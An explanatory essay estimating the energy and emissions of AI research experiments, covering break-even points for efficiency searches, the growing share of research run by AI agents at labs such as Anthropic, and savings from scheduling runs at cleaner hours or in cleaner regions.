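Google's 2025 paper *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* put the median text prompt in the Gemini app at 0.24 Wh. At that rate, a search that makes the model 10% more efficient saves 0.024 Wh per query. If the search uses 8.3 GWh, as much as all of Olmo 3's development, it takes about 350 billion queries to save that much energy. A service that handles a billion queries a day would reach that total in just under a year, while one that handles a million a day would need about 950 years.

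This is a strict test, because most of Olmo 3's experiments were meant to improve its answers, not its efficiency. A search that used 1% as much energy would break even after 3.5 billion queries. Heavy use of a model can therefore justify a large search, but the developer of a little-used model should run a small one or reuse someone else's result.

The answer also depends on the energy per query, which changes quickly. As models become more efficient, a further 10% reduction saves less energy per query, so a search takes more queries to break even. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, put the average ChatGPT query at 0.34 Wh in 2025, which would lower the break-even point to about 240 billion queries. *The environmental impact of ICT* (2026) quotes Google as saying that energy per median Gemini prompt had fallen 33-fold in a year. A year earlier, the median prompt would have used about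 8 Wh, and the same search would have broken even after about 10 billion queries.

Reasoning models write much longer answers, which take more energy and so lower the break-even point. In the batch-size experiment by Dos Santos Ferreira and colleagues, Google's small Gemma 3 model generated at most 2.67 tokens per joule. At that rate, an answer of 10,000 tokens would take about 1 Wh, and the break-even point would be around 80 billion answers. A median for short text prompts is a poor guide to the energy used by an AI agent that works on a task for hours.

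Here too, the result depends on which experiments are counted. The Gemma search could save as much energy as it used after a few thousand tokens. All of the researchers' experiments, including the failed and unpublished ones, used 10.61 kWh, 570 times as much as that search, though most of them served other purposes. At the same saving per token, it would take 2.7 million tokens to recover that total, which is still very few for a busy service.

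Users may respond to cheaper answers by asking for more, which is called the rebound effect. If the extra queries cancel half of the energy saving, the Olmo-sized search needs 700 billion queries instead of 350 billion to save as much energy as it used, and if they cancel all of the saving, it never recovers that energy.

### Experiments run by AI agents

Until recently, both compute and researchers' time limited the number of experiments. Someone had to think of an idea, write the code, start the run and read the results. AI agents can now do much of this, so trying an idea requires little beyond the computation.

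In March 2026, the researcher Andrej Karpathy released autoresearch, an open tool that anyone with a GPU can run at home. An agent edits the training code of a small language model, trains the model for five minutes and keeps the change if the result improves. It can run about 100 experiments in a night. On an H100 in a data center like Olmo 3's, each experiment would use about 0.1 kWh and the whole night about 10 kWh, excluding the energy that the agent itself uses. The Olmo 3 project used more than a million times as much electricity as one such night.

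Larger laboratories give agents far more compute. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an April 2026 demonstration in which nine agents worked in parallel on an AI safety problem. They proposed hypotheses, ran experiments and shared their findings for a total of 800 hours, using about $18,000 of compute. If all of that money had paid for GPUs at $2 an hour, the project would have used about 11 MWh. The agents closed 97% of a performance gap, while two human researchers closed 23% in a week. Because the agents had much more working time, these results don't show which approach used energy more efficiently.

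*Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes how Anthropic tracks AI's share of research, the oversight of agents and the allocation of compute. Anthropic estimated that AI-driven research and development took about 12% of its research compute from July 13 to 20, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). If Anthropic's research used about 3 TWh in the first half of the year, as estimated from its accounts, 12% of one week's use would be around 15 GWh, more than the whole Olmo 3 project used.

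EconoTimes does not define "AI-driven", but Anthropic classifies research tasks on a published scale. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, the scale comes from Epoch AI and runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. One level below full autonomy, the AI does most of a task from high-level instructions and people only supervise. According to Wheatley's *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (2026), as AI shifts from collaborating to leading, it makes more of the important decisions, such as which direction research should take.

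By August, Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's measured research work, up from less than 1% in February. This is a share of tasks, so it can't be compared directly with the 12%, which is a share of compute. The share of compute may be lower because people still direct most of the largest runs. If so, it could rise quickly once laboratories trust agents with those runs.

### Whether agents choose better runs or only more of them

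An agent could reduce energy use by reading earlier results, spotting a bug before a long run or predicting that an idea won't work. But if agents tested ten times as many ideas as people did, they would have to cut the energy per idea by 90% to keep total energy use the same. Stopping weak runs early can save that much compared with training every candidate fully, but a laboratory that already does so has already made most of that saving.

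The evidence on how well agents choose experiments is mixed. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a report for the evaluation organization METR, finds that public models usually match or beat skilled humans on METR's coding and optimization tasks. Hyperparameter search is similar to these tasks because each run produces a clear score. Inventing a new method is harder. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Epoch AI gave two models thousands of dollars' worth of experiments to develop a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Newer models did better, but they already knew of the method.

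Even good choices can increase total energy use, because better researchers make compute more valuable. In a July note, METR (2026) guessed that Anthropic's research would be twice as fast when its researchers were about 3.5 times as productive, since progress also depends on compute. Greenblatt's formula gives the same result (3.5^0.55 ≈ 2). A laboratory could then double its progress without using more electricity for experiments. But if it also used 3.5 times as much compute, its progress would be 3.5 times as fast. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic would have a strong incentive to scale up its compute in this way.

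The two possibilities are hard to separate in practice. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined internal data on the company's research. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) summarizes the main result as Anthropic improving its models at about twice its previous pace on well-defined tasks. The estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the analysis. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it.

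Tadepalli disputes the 80% figure, arguing that AI's share falls below half after accounting for growth in research compute. METR could be right about training compute and still have given too little weight to research compute, which is a different quantity. Outsiders can't resolve this disagreement because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but that the analysis of possible bottlenecks was among the redactions. A shortage of compute for experiments would be an obvious possible bottleneck.

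Research agents will probably run more experiments, which would increase energy use. They can keep a cluster busy at night and at weekends, when its GPUs would otherwise sit idle and draw perhaps a third as much power or less. They also give laboratories a reason to buy more chips. Anthropic has discussed limiting agents' share of compute, but that wouldn't limit the total, because other teams could use the remaining hours. Only a limit on capacity or total power would guarantee lower electricity use.

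### Moving experiments to cleaner hours

A laboratory can lower its emissions by choosing when its experiments run, even if it runs just as many. Experiments are easier to reschedule than user requests because nobody is waiting for an instant reply, and a run that saves its state can stop and continue later.

Dodge, Prewitt and colleagues (2022) tested how much the start time of a training job affects its emissions in *Measuring the Carbon Intensity of AI in Cloud Instances*, using the recorded energy use of 11 jobs and carbon data for 16 cloud regions. For a job that took less than half an hour, choosing the lowest-emission start time within a day cut emissions by more than 30% in several regions. For a language model that trained for eight days, the reduction was below 1.5%, because a long run passes through hours of high and low carbon intensity whenever it starts. Pausing long runs when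 carbon intensity is high can cut emissions more, but makes the runs take longer.

Waiting several days to run a job can also reduce its emissions. Based on French figures for March 2023, a job run on the 5th would have caused 53% fewer emissions than the same job run on the 29th. The team has to know the emissions forecast and be able to wait. Waiting is easier for a final ablation than for a test whose result is needed for the next decision.

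Pausing jobs on a full cluster is expensive. If a GPU in Texas stops for the four hours of the day with the highest carbon intensity, say twice the average, and does the same work later at the average level, it avoids about 1.7 kg of emissions. But leaving a $2-an-hour GPU idle for four hours costs $8, or about $4,800 per tonne avoided, which is far above any likely carbon price. It is cheaper to reorder the queue so that jobs with low power draw run when carbon intensity is high and pretraining tests run when it is low. Small teams whose machines are sometimes idle can delay runs at no extra cost.

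### Moving experiments to cleaner places

Dodge, Prewitt and colleagues found that choosing the region reduced emissions more than choosing the time. The Moshi estimates imply about 41 grams of CO2 per kWh in Paris, compared with 332 for Olmo 3 in Texas. At the Paris rate, the 8.3 GWh used to develop Olmo 3 would have caused around 340 tonnes of emissions instead of 2,757.

This saving assumes that France's average electricity mix meets the extra demand. If the demand instead reduces France's electricity exports to countries that burn more coal and gas, those countries' emissions rise and the real saving is smaller. If another customer rents the Texas GPUs, emissions there stay the same and the move only limits the increase in France. The clearest saving comes from choosing a location with low-carbon electricity before building a data center.

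Cleaner electricity can also consume more water. The Moshi figures work out to about 3.6 liters of water per kWh in France, compared with 1.29 for Olmo 3. Moving all of Olmo 3's development to France would have raised its water consumption from about 10.7 million to 29.5 million liters and avoided roughly 2,400 tonnes of CO2 emissions, which is about 8 liters of extra water per kilogram of CO2 avoided. That may be worthwhile where water is plentiful but not during a drought. Wind and solar power avoid most of this trade-off because they consume very little water.
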